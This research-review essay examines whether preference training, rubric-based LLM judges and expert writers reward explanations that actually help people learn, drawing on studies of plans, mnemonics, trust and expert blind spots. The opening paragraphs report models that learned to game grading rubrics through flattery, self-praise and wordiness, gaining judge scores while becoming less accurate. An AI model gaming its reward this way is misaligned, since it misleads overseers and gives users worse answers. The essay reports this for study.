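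But even with the strong judge, the trained medical model had learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of other qualities. The three stronger judges preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's responses as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and under 9% for being correct or leaving something out. These results aren't conclusive, because judges without a rubric have biases too and each set-up had only one training run.

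This could happen with the medical test. A rubric might require the response to mention base rates, state Bayes' theorem and give an answer of about 2%. The polished reply would get full marks. A criterion such as "explains that the user has swapped two percentages" would favour the other reply, but only someone who knew about this user's mistake could write it. Other work studies rubric exploitation more generally. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the tricks that models learn. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template no longer gets a high score. This makes a rubric harder to exploit but doesn't supply missing criteria.

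Verifiable rewards have the best evidence behind them. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on whether its answers were correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This deals with much of the problem for facts, calculations and code. But a reward for correctness can't distinguish between the two medical replies, because both give the correct 2%. To do that, the reward would have to depend on what the user does next, such as whether they get 17% in the new case.

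## Whether the responses people prefer are the ones that help them

To test whether preference training rewards the responses that help people, researchers need to know which of two responses people prefer and which helps them more. Developers usually collect only the preferences. The few researchers who have collected both have found that people pick the more helpful response only slightly more often than they would by chance.

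### Choosing between plans

Balepur and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They built a website called Planorama, where people answered difficult questions using step-by-step plans from language models. Half of the 300 questions were maths word problems, and half were trivia questions that required looking up several facts. Each question had two plans, which differed in length, detail and strategy. The plans told people what to work out at each step but gave no answers.

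About two-thirds of the participants first saw each question with both plans. They chose the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The website then gave them one of the plans at random and showed it one step at a time. They had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for maths and a search tool for trivia. The other participants went straight to using a plan and did about equally well, so comparing the plans first didn't seem to affect success. Altogether, 126 people made 5,584 comparisons and used plans 4,388 times.

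A plan counted as more helpful if people who used it got the answer right on their first try more often and took less time. Different people used the two plans for a question, so the researchers combined these measures using item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for differences in people's skill.

They also tried other ways of predicting the more helpful plan. They asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to judge the plans, scored the plans with six reward models, and had an agent built on GPT-4o follow the plans. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

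| How the plan was chosen | Picked the more helpful plan in maths | Picked the more helpful plan in trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Most people preferred it | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o preferred it | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| A reward model scored it higher (range for six models) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| The AI agent did better with it | 57.3% | 62.7% |

The percentages for people count a tied vote as half right. Balepur and colleagues report that most people preferred the less helpful plan for 129 questions. Together, these figures imply that most preferred the more helpful plan for 152 questions and that the vote was tied for 19. A lead of 152 to 129 is small enough to be due to chance.

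In trivia, all six reward models were better at predicting which plan people preferred than which plan helped them. This was true of only two of the six in maths, so there is mixed evidence that reward models learn what people prefer rather than what helps them.

There was rarely a clear difference in accuracy or speed between people using the plan they wanted and people using the one they had rejected. Plans were assigned at random, so about half the time people had to use the rejected plan. This comparison tests whether people choose well for themselves, which they might do even if they are bad at predicting what helps others. It is more convincing than the percentages in the table because it doesn't require deciding which plan was better overall.

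That decision is difficult because people used each plan only eight or nine times on average. If people succeed 80% of the time with one plan and 70% with the other, and nine people try each, the better plan will come out ahead only about 70% of the time, counting draws as half. Even a perfect judge would appear to be right only 70% of the time, and a score of 55.7% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 65%. People may therefore be somewhat better at choosing plans than the table suggests. But the measure of helpfulness can't be pure noise, since the agent's results matched it 62.7% of the time in trivia.

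### Why people chose the worse plan

In one of the maths problems, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game she makes 4 free throws, worth one point each, and 5 two-point shots. The question is how many three-point shots she makes per game.

One plan starts with the totals for all 15 games. Of the 345 points, 60 come from free throws and 150 from two-point shots, which leaves 135 points. That is 45 three-point shots, or 3 per game. The other plan starts with the average per game, 345 / 15 = 23 points. Subtracting 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-point shots leaves 9 points, or 3 three-point shots.

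Most people preferred the plan that used totals, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right on their first try, compared with everyone who used the other plan. Balepur and colleagues suspect people chose the more familiar method, because students often learn to add up before dividing. The plan with totals also involves larger numbers and more multiplication, which people may not notice until they work through it.

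In another maths problem, neat structure misled everyone into preferring a plan that led to the wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round. In a trivia question about the film director Andrew Stanton, people preferred a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" to one that mentioned his "major films". Five people then searched for "biggest box office hit" and ended up on an irrelevant page.

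The researchers already knew which plan had worked better when they chose these cases, so their explanations are partly guesswork. They also tested more systematically whether simple features of the plans predicted people's preferences. People tended to choose plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. In maths they liked repetitive wording, which can make a plan look organised, and in trivia they liked plans that repeated words from the question. None of these features predicted which maths plan helped more. In trivia, shorter plans did help, so people were partly right to prefer them.

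So an impressive response is not always a long one. But in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), which looked at explanations of why a system had recommended something, both people and language models gave higher ratings to longer explanations and to ones that were harder to read. People may want more detail when they only have to read an explanation, and less when they have to carry out every step themselves. If so, a developer can't correct for people's tastes with a single rule about length.

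Features such as length and wording explained only 12–14% of the variation in people's preferences between plans, but they explained 37% of the variation in the preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models in maths, and 58% in trivia. Replacing human raters with models could therefore make training depend more on superficial features.

Checking that plans are correct wouldn't solve the problem either. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and the AI agent to use the least helpful plans. In most of them, the person or agent made a mistake while carrying out a correct step. For example, one step was to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by a price, and someone counted six letters instead of seven.

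### Choosing between memory aids

Planorama measured only whether people succeeded while they had a plan in front of them. An earlier study from the same group, *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), came closer to measuring learning. Students used a flashcard app to learn difficult English words for the GRE, an American graduate school admission exam. The app showed them mnemonics from a language model called SMART, which the researchers built on LLaMA-2, now an old model. Each mnemonic linked a word to a simpler one that sounded similar. For example, "benevolent", which means kind, sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind.

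When a student got a word wrong, the app showed one of two mnemonics and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. It kept bringing the word back until the student typed its meaning correctly, and counted the tries. When a student got a word right, the app showed both mnemonics and asked which would help them learn better. Over three months, 45 students provided 2,684 ratings, choices and learning records.

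Students learned faster with the mnemonic that had the higher average rating in 50.7% of 73 pairs, and with the one that won the direct comparisons in only 40.7% of 59 pairs. Ratings and comparisons agreed with each other more often, in 67.5% of 80 pairs. All three figures exclude ties. The correlation between a student's rating of a mnemonic and the number of tries that student then needed was only −0.06. It would be strongly negative if students could tell what would help them, because higher ratings would go with fewer tries.

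The 40.7% is not enough evidence to conclude that students preferred the worse mnemonics. It represents 24 of 59 pairs, and a result at least this far from half would happen about one time in five if students' choices had nothing to do with learning. The number of tries is also a noisy measure, because only a few students studied with each mnemonic, and it doesn't show whether they remembered the word a week later. Students also compared mnemonics only for words they had just got right, when they may not have needed either one.

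### Combining what students liked with what they learned

The researchers still wanted to use students' opinions in training, partly because a bizarre or offensive mnemonic can be easy to remember. They combined the ratings, comparisons and learning records in a Bayesian model, which uses Bayes' theorem to estimate a mnemonic's effectiveness, θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1. At first, the model treats every value of θ as equally likely.

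The model assumes that θ affects how often a mnemonic wins comparisons, what ratings it gets, and how quickly students learn the word. For learning, the formula is

P(a student needs t tries) = p × (1 − p)^(t − 1), where p = sigmoid(a × θ + b)

The probability of getting the word right on any one try is p, so a student needs two tries on average if p is 0.5, and 1.25 if p is 0.8. The model estimates a and b from the data. It uses similar formulas for comparisons and ratings, and estimates θ from all three kinds of data together. The mnemonic with the higher θ wins its pair. The researchers trained SMART on these winners and losers with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that doesn't need a separate reward model.

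The comparisons alone produced a winner in 348 pairs. Combining the data added 129 training pairs, 117 in which the comparison was a tie and 12 that had no comparison. GPT-4 rated mnemonics from the model trained on the larger set better than those from the model trained only on comparisons 28% of the time, worse 18% of the time, and tied the rest of the time. When both models were trained on the same pairs, the choice of measure made no clear difference. Two experts on mnemonics judged SMART's mnemonics to be about as good as GPT-4's, and a professional writer's to be better than both.

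However, no students studied with the newly trained model, so it is unclear whether the method improves learning. The method also uses a single number for both liking a mnemonic and learning from it, which can't represent both if they have little to do with each other. The combined measure and the students' comparisons had different winners in only about 20% of pairs, so the training data still mostly reflected what students liked.

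### Explanations that LLM judges rate highly

LLM judges can also give high scores to explanations that don't teach people anything. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of how to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults into two equal groups, so either result rules out one group.

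Three LLM judges scored explanations that several language models had produced together. They rated this kind of explanation above hand-written ones that had helped people learn other tasks in earlier experiments. The researchers then checked for errors and picked one high-scoring explanation for each of three lessons. They divided 144 people into groups that practised on circuits with no explanation, with these explanations, or with short ones by human experts. Afterwards, the groups' performance did not differ significantly on circuits, water pipes or lists.

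The explanations for the third lesson show how different the two styles were. The experts told people in three sentences to work out the two groups that each test would produce, and to choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The language models' version gave the same advice in about 300 words, introduced a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder", and ended with a comparison to binary search, a standard method for searching sorted lists. The judges had been told to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, so the high scores are not surprising.

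There is some evidence that the experts' short explanations worked better. Among the 56 people who did best on their first problem, those who got the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who got no explanation or the language models' version. But this analysis was exploratory and had fewer than 20 people per group on average. The judges also used the experts' circuit explanations only as reference answers and never scored them, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two styles they would have preferred.

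### Helpfulness and trust

People can find an AI's explanation helpful without getting better at judging whether its answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested this with 125 high school graduates, who saw problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI had answered half of the problems incorrectly. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right. They also reported whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

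| What people saw with the AI's answer | Found it helpful | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | not asked | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
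| The model's full reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

People were most likely to find the one-sided argument helpful, but it also led them to accept the most wrong answers. They were least likely to find the model's full reasoning helpful, although they were slightly better at judging answers when they had it. Training a model on these opinions would favour the one-sided argument.

The differences are small, though. With 25 people in each group, each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, so even the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance. One-sided arguments also made people accept more correct answers, and people who saw them judged a little better overall than people who saw no explanation.

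The researchers conclude that common kinds of explanation create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for those who saw a one-sided argument and 40.9% for those who saw arguments on both sides. The study is better evidence that hearing both sides may help than that explanations do harm.

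The kind of explanation also affected whether people's opinions were a good guide to what helped them. When people found arguments for and against helpful, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly, compared with 50.9% when they didn't. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they judged only 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% when they didn't. People who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers, although only half were correct.

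### Evidence that preferences are informative

Two studies of medical summaries for the general public reached different conclusions about whether ratings reflect understanding. Guo, Sohn and Leroy (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, found that people rated summaries by language models about as highly as those by humans, but understood them less well. In Chan, Han and colleagues' *ReLay* (2026), ratings favoured the summaries people understood better. Fifty people without medical training each read three summaries by experts. They then asked a chatbot questions about three other medical studies, and it wrote summaries based on their questions. They rated the chatbot's summaries higher on all nine qualities in the survey, and their average comprehension score rose from 9.03 to 9.83.

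Part of this improvement may have come from practice, since people always saw the experts' summaries first, and part from the conversation with the chatbot. But the format people rated higher was also the one they understood better.

Chan and colleagues nevertheless found almost no correlation between the ratings and comprehension scores of different people. This doesn't contradict the other result. A generous rater need not understand more than a harsh one, but both may give a higher rating to the summary they understand better. Preference training depends on comparisons between responses, so the lack of correlation between people is weak evidence against it. The same applies to the −0.06 in the SMART study, which combined ratings from students who may have had different standards.

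People may also prefer explanations that are easier to follow to their conclusion. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took a language model's reasoning for a medical calculation, removed any stated answer, and gave it to other models. The models gave the same answer up to 66% of the time with the shared reasoning and 25% of the time without it. Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare then rated reasoning from four versions of the system, and tended to prefer the versions whose reasoning made the models agree more.

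This suggests that people notice when an explanation leads clearly to a conclusion, but the conclusion may be false. The shared reasoning also made models agree on wrong answers, and people's ratings followed agreement more closely than accuracy. Four versions are too few to rule out a coincidence, and the raters didn't have to use the explanations for anything.

People rarely choose an obviously bad option, which may be the best evidence that preferences contain useful information. Both Planorama and the mnemonic app included pairs with one clearly worse option to catch people who weren't paying attention. Only seven people failed these checks in Planorama, and only two of 47 students failed them in the app. The near-chance results come from pairs in which both options were reasonable. Such pairs are likely to make up a larger share of what raters see as assistants improve.

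### What this means for preference training

When two responses are both reasonable, people's preferences are a poor guide to which one will help them more. None of these studies convincingly shows that people systematically prefer the less helpful response. The case against preference training would be stronger if they did, but it is still serious.

The cases from Planorama suggest that raters share some of their mistakes, such as favouring a familiar method or a neat layout. Random mistakes would only weaken the training signal, but shared ones teach the model the raters' preferences, which helps users only if those preferences happen to be useful. Shorter plans, for instance, helped people with trivia but made no clear difference in maths.

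The most direct test would be to train one assistant on preferences and another on results, then compare the people who use them. The closest example among these studies is *RLHS* (2025), which trained small Llama models to advise people on shopping, restaurants and university courses. Training on ratings given straight after the advice raised satisfaction but made the advice less useful. The advice became more useful when raters first saw a simulation of what happened after they followed it.

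The effects of an explanation are harder to simulate than those of a purchase. A shopper soon finds out whether a product has the feature they wanted, while someone who has misunderstood a medical test may not find out for years.

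## Why experts misjudge what beginners understand

If people can't reliably tell which explanation helped them, developers could instead ask experts to rate explanations or write good ones for a model to copy. Experts can check that an explanation is correct, but knowing a subject well can make it harder to judge whether a beginner would follow it. Education researchers call this the expert blind spot, and language models that learn from experts' writing might have it too.

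### How practice hides difficulty

A learner driver has to remember to check the blind spot before changing lanes, but after years of driving does it without thinking. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explain that as steps become automatic, people lose track of how to break a skill into parts, which can make them worse teachers. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, in *Expert Blind Spot*, add that beginners work through each step deliberately and can describe it afterwards, while experts are less likely to remember what they did. Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to build experts' judgement into early AI systems, because the experts often described their own strategies incompletely or wrongly.

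Experts also combine facts into larger units. Chess masters who glance at a position from a real game recall it more accurately than novices because they remember familiar groups of pieces. They lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random, since those groups no longer appear.

Larrick and Feiler reprint a passage from a 1972 experiment that lets readers feel what it is like to lack such a unit. It describes sorting things into groups, taking care not to do too many at once, and later putting everything in its place. Most people remember little of it, but those who know beforehand that it is about doing laundry remember the main steps in order. Anyone with laundry in mind finds the passage easy to follow and has little reason to suspect that other readers are lost.

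In the medical example, "base rate" is a single idea to a statistician, but a beginner has to notice that the disease is rare, realise that healthy people therefore far outnumber ill ones, and see that 5% of a very large group can be more people than 99% of a tiny one. The reply with Bayes' theorem covers all of this in one closing sentence about base rates, and an expert could easily think that is enough.

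### Predicting which algebra problems are hard

Suppose a waiter multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and finds that he earned $81.90. How much does he make per hour? The same problem as an equation is

x × 6 + 66 = 81.90

Students do better with the story than with the equation, even though the equation looks easier because it is shorter and they don't have to translate a story into symbols. *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000) reports that 76 students at an urban American high school, who had studied algebra for about a year or longer, solved 59% of story problems of this kind and 37% of the matching equations. A year later, another 171 students solved 60% and 29%.

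Students usually didn't translate the story into an equation. They worked backwards, subtracting the $66 in tips from $81.90 to get $15.90, then dividing by 6 hours to get $2.65. Working backwards and trying out numbers each succeeded about 70% of the time, while manipulating symbols succeeded about half the time. Students left 30% of the equations blank. The story itself mattered less than one might think. When the problem described the same steps in words without a story ("starting with some number..."), students still solved 54% in the first group and 48% in the second.

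In another study from the same year, *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development*, Nathan and Koedinger asked 105 teachers to rank problems like these from easiest to hardest for their students. High school teachers, who had the most training in maths, made the worst predictions, and middle school teachers made the best. Nathan and colleagues report that the rank correlation between the teachers' order and the students' results was 0.73 for the 30 middle school teachers and 0 for the 39 high school teachers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

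The high school teachers thought algebra story problems would be the hardest. They reasoned that equations were "pure math", while a story also required students to understand the language and translate it. The middle school teachers correctly expected students to invent their own methods.

These correlations are rough because they compare the order of only six types of problem. The teachers were also thinking of their own students, and some high school teachers may have taught older students who were comfortable with equations. Textbooks could also be responsible. In the study with the waiter problem, 67 teachers' rankings matched their textbooks (a correlation of 0.87) more closely than students' results (0.61). The teachers correctly expected algebra to be harder than arithmetic, but only 12% consistently ranked equations as harder than the versions in words. Even among 35 researchers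 from an online discussion group on teaching algebra, only 23% ranked them that way.

Some evidence suggests that expertise itself plays a part. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, studied 48 trainee secondary school teachers. Those with more advanced maths education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems. This was true whatever programme they were in and whatever they planned to teach, so the kind of class they were preparing for can't explain it. But people who choose advanced maths may have found equations easy from the start, in which case their aptitude would matter more than what they later learned.

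Mathematicians may have made a similar mistake with a whole curriculum. From the 1950s, the American "New Math" movement rebuilt school maths around set theory and number theory, the foundations of university maths. Nathan and colleagues argue that the movement failed because its designers expected students to understand maths once they saw its logical structure. Critics at the time also complained that nobody had prepared the teachers properly.

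Whether a story or an equation is easier depends on the problem. Nathan and Koedinger cite a study in which middle school students did better with stories when a problem needed one operation, but better with equations when it needed two and included negative numbers. Working backwards doesn't work when the unknown appears twice. If 6 hours' pay plus $66 equals 10 hours' pay plus $50, there is no final total to start from, so an equation becomes useful. A teacher has to know where students' own methods, such as working backwards, fail.

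### Predicting how long beginners will take

Experts also underestimate how much time beginners need. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long beginners would take on tasks such as saving a voicemail message on a mobile phone, then an unfamiliar device. According to the online course company OpenSesame, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time.

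Hinds tried to improve the experts' predictions by asking them to think back to when they were learning and by giving them a list of problems that beginners often have, but neither helped. The experts divided the task into as many steps as beginners did, but misjudged how hard each step would be. So forgetting steps can't be the whole explanation for the blind spot. An expert could write an explanation that includes every step and still spend too little time on the one that confuses people.

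### The curse of knowledge

Another possible explanation is that people can't ignore what they know when they imagine someone who doesn't know it. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, introduced the name "curse of knowledge" for this, which their colleague Robin Hogarth had suggested. Economists usually assumed that a well-informed person could work out what a less informed person would think. Camerer and colleagues proposed that the well-informed person's guess lands somewhere in between:

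guess about others' estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × others' actual estimate

If w is 0, the person sets their extra knowledge aside completely. If w is 1, they assume everyone else knows what they know.

The formula also applies loosely to the medical question, which about 23% of the people at Harvard got right. An expert with w = 0 would guess that 23% of such people get it right, and one with w = 1 would guess 100%. An expert with w = 0.3 would guess 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 23, or about 46%, twice the true figure. This expert might well decide that the question needs little explanation.

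Camerer and colleagues had 51 business students predict eight companies' earnings for 1980 from reports on earlier years. Other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and could earn money by guessing the first group's average prediction. Their guesses were biased towards the actual earnings. Students who had not seen the 1980 figures showed no such bias when they made the same guesses, so knowing the answer caused the bias.

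One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 per share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that buying another company had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents, and that the effect should be smaller the next year. Someone who knows the 1980 figure can see that these 30 cents account for the increase, and may assume any reader would have noticed them. Similarly, the rarity of the disease seems like an obvious clue to someone who already knows the answer is 2%.

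The bias was hard to remove. Students who were told the first group's real average after each guess did no better than students who weren't, though this comparison had only 13 students in one group and 19 in the other. The bias fell by about half when students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, but teachers and writers rarely have anything like a market to correct them.

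Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, found signs of a different cause. They gave 131 students the same 40 trivia questions three times. Each time a question appeared, students answered it, saw the correct answer and estimated how many other people would know it without studying. The table shows how the results changed as the students learned.

| | Round 1 | Round 3 |
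|---|---|---|
| Questions the students answered correctly | 43% | 88% |
| Their average estimate for other people | 53% | 57% |
| Correlation between their estimates and the questions' real difficulty | 0.55 | 0.49 |

People in a separate group that had not studied answered 44% of the questions correctly on average. The students therefore overestimated other people from the start, and slightly more as they learned. They also became a little worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. This second problem is more serious for someone writing an explanation, because a writer who can't tell which step is hard doesn't know where to slow down. If the writer only overestimated readers by the same amount everywhere, they could explain everything more slowly.

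Tullis and Feder think the students lost a useful clue as they learned. At first, a student who struggled with a question could guess that others would struggle too. Once the students had learned the answers, nearly every question felt easy, so their own experience was a weaker guide to what others would find hard. They also relied on that experience less as they learned. In another experiment, making people rely less on their own experience did not improve their estimates. This suggests that experts mainly lack information about beginners, and that telling them to forget what they know won't give them that information.

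The changes were small, and trivia questions test single facts, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well experts predict misunderstandings. Hinds's list of common problems also complicates the argument, because it gave experts information about beginners and still didn't help. Perhaps a general list is too vague to show how much each problem slows people down. Other experiments have told experts what a particular layperson knows.

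### Knowing how beginners go wrong

Some people do know a lot about beginners' difficulties, because they have taught the same topic many times. In 1986, the American educational psychologist Lee Shulman named this kind of knowledge "pedagogical content knowledge". It includes knowing the typical mistakes, which explanations correct them, what makes a topic easy or hard, and which analogies and diagrams suit it. *Pedagogical Content Knowledge as a Lens for Transforming Teaching* describes how a teacher might use it to notice that a student has a misconception or a gap, work out what it is, then choose and carry out a way to fix it.

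In the medical example, a teacher could start from the user's wrong answer.

| User's answer | Likely mistake | A reply that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Confusing the share of ill people who test positive with the share of positive results that are real | Ask which group of people the 99% describes |
| 95% | Subtracting the 5% false positive rate from 100% | Count the healthy people who test positive (about 50) and compare them with the one ill person |
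| 0.1% | Giving the share of all people who are ill and ignoring the test | Point out that about 949 of the 999 healthy people test negative, so the user is not one of them |

All three users need to reach the same 2%, but a reply written for one could miss another's mistake. A user who answers 0.1% already understands that the disease is rare, so more explanation of base rates wouldn't help. The mistakes in the table are only guesses, since someone could also say 99% because it was the one number they remembered, so a careful teacher would ask how the user got the answer.

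The topic is hard partly because the two percentages sound alike. The best way to present it depends on who is asking. In the South Korean trial, counting people worked better for beginners, while the formula worked better for students who had already taken a class.

A statistician could use Bayes' theorem to calculate the 2%, but not to work out that the most common answer among the people at Harvard was 95%. The researchers learned that by asking them.

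People with similar knowledge of a subject can plan very differently, as Grossman found in a 1990 study of six English teachers, summarised by Nathan and colleagues. All six knew literature well, but only three had trained as teachers. When they chose books for an imaginary class of 14- and 15-year-olds, the trained teachers took 78% from literature for young people. The others took 72% from the classics, and expected students to be as interested in literature as they remembered being themselves. Six teachers are too few to show that training caused the difference, and the study doesn't establish which class would have learned more.

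Classroom experience also seems to help teachers judge what a student understands. In *Where experience makes a difference*, novice teachers tended to mistake students who overestimated themselves for strong students. The novices paid attention to how often students raised their hands and took part, and sometimes thought poor contributions were good. Experienced teachers considered more kinds of evidence and checked them against each other.

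Researchers can test some of this knowledge directly. *Identifying and dealing with student errors in the mathematics classroom* describes a test in which teachers first think about which mistakes students are likely to make on a topic. They then see three students' solutions, two correct and one with a typical error, and have four seconds to pick out the wrong one. That is too little time to check the maths, so teachers have to recognise the error as one they expected.

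### Whether this knowledge helps students learn

Three large studies have linked teachers' knowledge of this kind to how much their students learn. Hill, Rowan and Ball (2005) tested American primary school teachers on the maths they need for teaching, which includes explaining rules and judging students' unusual methods. First- and third-grade students whose teachers scored higher made larger gains over a year, even after the researchers accounted for other differences between students and between teachers.

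However, this test mixed knowledge of maths with knowledge of how to teach it (pedagogical content knowledge), and critics object that the two are hard to separate. For example, a teacher can't explain why 95% is wrong without understanding probability. Baumert and colleagues (2010) measured the two separately among maths teachers in German secondary schools. They were closely related but distinguishable, and pedagogical content knowledge predicted students' progress better. Baumert and colleagues still considered a good understanding of maths necessary for pedagogical content knowledge.

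Sadler and colleagues (2013) measured teachers' knowledge of the subject separately from their knowledge of students' mistakes, in a study of 181 middle school science teachers and 9,556 students. For each multiple-choice question, they asked teachers for the correct answer and the wrong answer they thought students would choose most often. On questions with one very popular wrong answer, students learned much more if their teacher could name it than if the teacher knew only the correct answer. On other questions, it was enough for the teacher to know the correct answer. Tullis and Feder cite the study as evidence that teachers tend to overestimate what their students know.

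None of these studies randomly assigned teachers to learn about students' mistakes, so the teachers who knew more about them may have been better in other ways. This is less of a concern for Sadler and colleagues' results, because a teacher who was better at everything should have helped students on both kinds of question. Their findings also suggest that an explainer who knows the subject but not beginners' mistakes may do well on a topic beginners know nothing about, but struggle with one they already misunderstand, such as the medical test.

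### When experts explain better

Experts' explanations can also help beginners apply what they learn to new tasks. In *Bothered by Abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) had experts and beginners write instructions for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts' instructions were more abstract and advanced, with fewer concrete statements. Novices who followed the beginners' instructions did better on that circuit and reported fewer problems. But when novices moved on to a different, related task, those who had learned from experts did better. Hinds and colleagues think the abstract ideas helped these novices apply what they had learned.

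This makes it harder to say who explains better. Someone who checked only the first circuit would prefer the beginners' instructions, but the experts' instructions were more useful for near transfer, which means solving a new problem that needs the same ideas. That advantage may depend on the topic, since counting people, the more concrete method, also helped beginners more with problems outside medicine. An explanation could also use both approaches, for example by counting 1,000 people for the medical test and then pointing out that the same reasoning works for any rare condition and any test that sometimes gives false positives.

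## Whether language models share the experts' blind spot

The suspicion that language models share the experts' blind spot combines three claims: that models can't predict what beginners find hard, can't imitate how beginners think, and can't explain things to them. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a doctor who can't convincingly play a confused patient may still be good at clearing up a real patient's confusion.

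### Predicting what people find hard

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models could estimate the difficulty of 4,183 questions from four exams. The researchers chose exams with records of how real test-takers had done. More than 300 medical students, for example, had tried each question from the American medical licensing exam. The models saw each question with its correct answer. The researchers compared each model's difficulty ranking with the ranking from test-takers' results, using a rank correlation like the one for the algebra teachers.

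| Exam | Average correlation for the 21 models | Best single model | Share of the hardest third of questions that at least 19 models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.36 (GPT-5) | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.49 (GPT-4.1) | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.50 (DeepSeek-R1) | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 0.41 | 0.56 (Qwen2.5-32B) | 32.2% |

A correlation of 0.13 is very weak. A model with that correlation would pick the harder of two random medical questions roughly 54% of the time. The models also rated most questions as easier than they were.

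The last column suggests a reason. When the models took the exams themselves, 70.4% of the medical questions that students found hardest were each solved by at least 19 of the 21 models, compared with 75.6% of all the medical questions. The questions that were hard for students were therefore only slightly harder than average for the models. Tullis and Feder's students could at first use their own struggles as a clue to difficulty, but most of these models never had that clue on the medical exam.

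The models made little use of the clue even when it was available. Given one question that a model got right and one it got wrong, the model rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the models saw the correct answers when they rated the questions, which may have made the questions seem easier, as it does for people.

Li and colleagues showed that models judge difficulty badly, but they didn't ask doctors or teachers to rate the same questions. So their study doesn't show that models are worse at this than human experts, some of whom also judge difficulty very badly.

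Newer models are better at judging the medical questions. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.443 for Claude Opus 5 on 201 questions from the same medical set, which corresponds to picking the harder of two questions about 65% of the time. The best system in a 2024 competition on the same 201 questions reached only 0.25. On 158 questions from an exam for physician assistants, Claude Opus 5 reached 0.488. These correlations are respectable because the people who write medical exams deliberately remove the obvious signs of difficulty, such as long-winded questions and misleading details.

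But a model doesn't necessarily get better at judging difficulty as it gets better at answering. GPT-5 had a lower average correlation across the four exams (0.34) than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44). *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a large reading and writing test, where GPT-4.1 gave the most accurate difficulty levels and the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate them. Every language model had trouble recognising the hard questions.

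Telling models what makes questions hard doesn't reliably help either. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), Xiong, Walker and Jiang gave Claude Opus 5 hundreds of exam questions with their real difficulty and had it write a guide to the patterns. The guide sensibly explains that questions are harder when some details mislead or several answers look plausible. One easy question asks which finding would best support a diagnosis of sleep apnoea in a man who snores and is drowsy during the day, and everything in the question points to the answer, obesity. But when 12 models, including GPT-5.6, rated the difficulty of new questions, the guide did not consistently improve their rankings. It may have been too general, like the list of common problems that failed to help Hinds's experts.

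Language models predict difficulty poorly, though the best recent ones do clearly better than chance. Exam questions are an imperfect test of what an explainer needs. Someone explaining Bayes' theorem has to know which step will confuse the reader, but a medical exam question can be hard simply because few students have learned a particular fact.

### Imitating a beginner

To see where a weak student would fail, Li and colleagues told each model to answer as a student with a limited grasp of the subject. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 fell from 94.6% to 93.9% on the medical exam, while DeepSeek-R1 rose slightly, from 96.1% to 96.6%.

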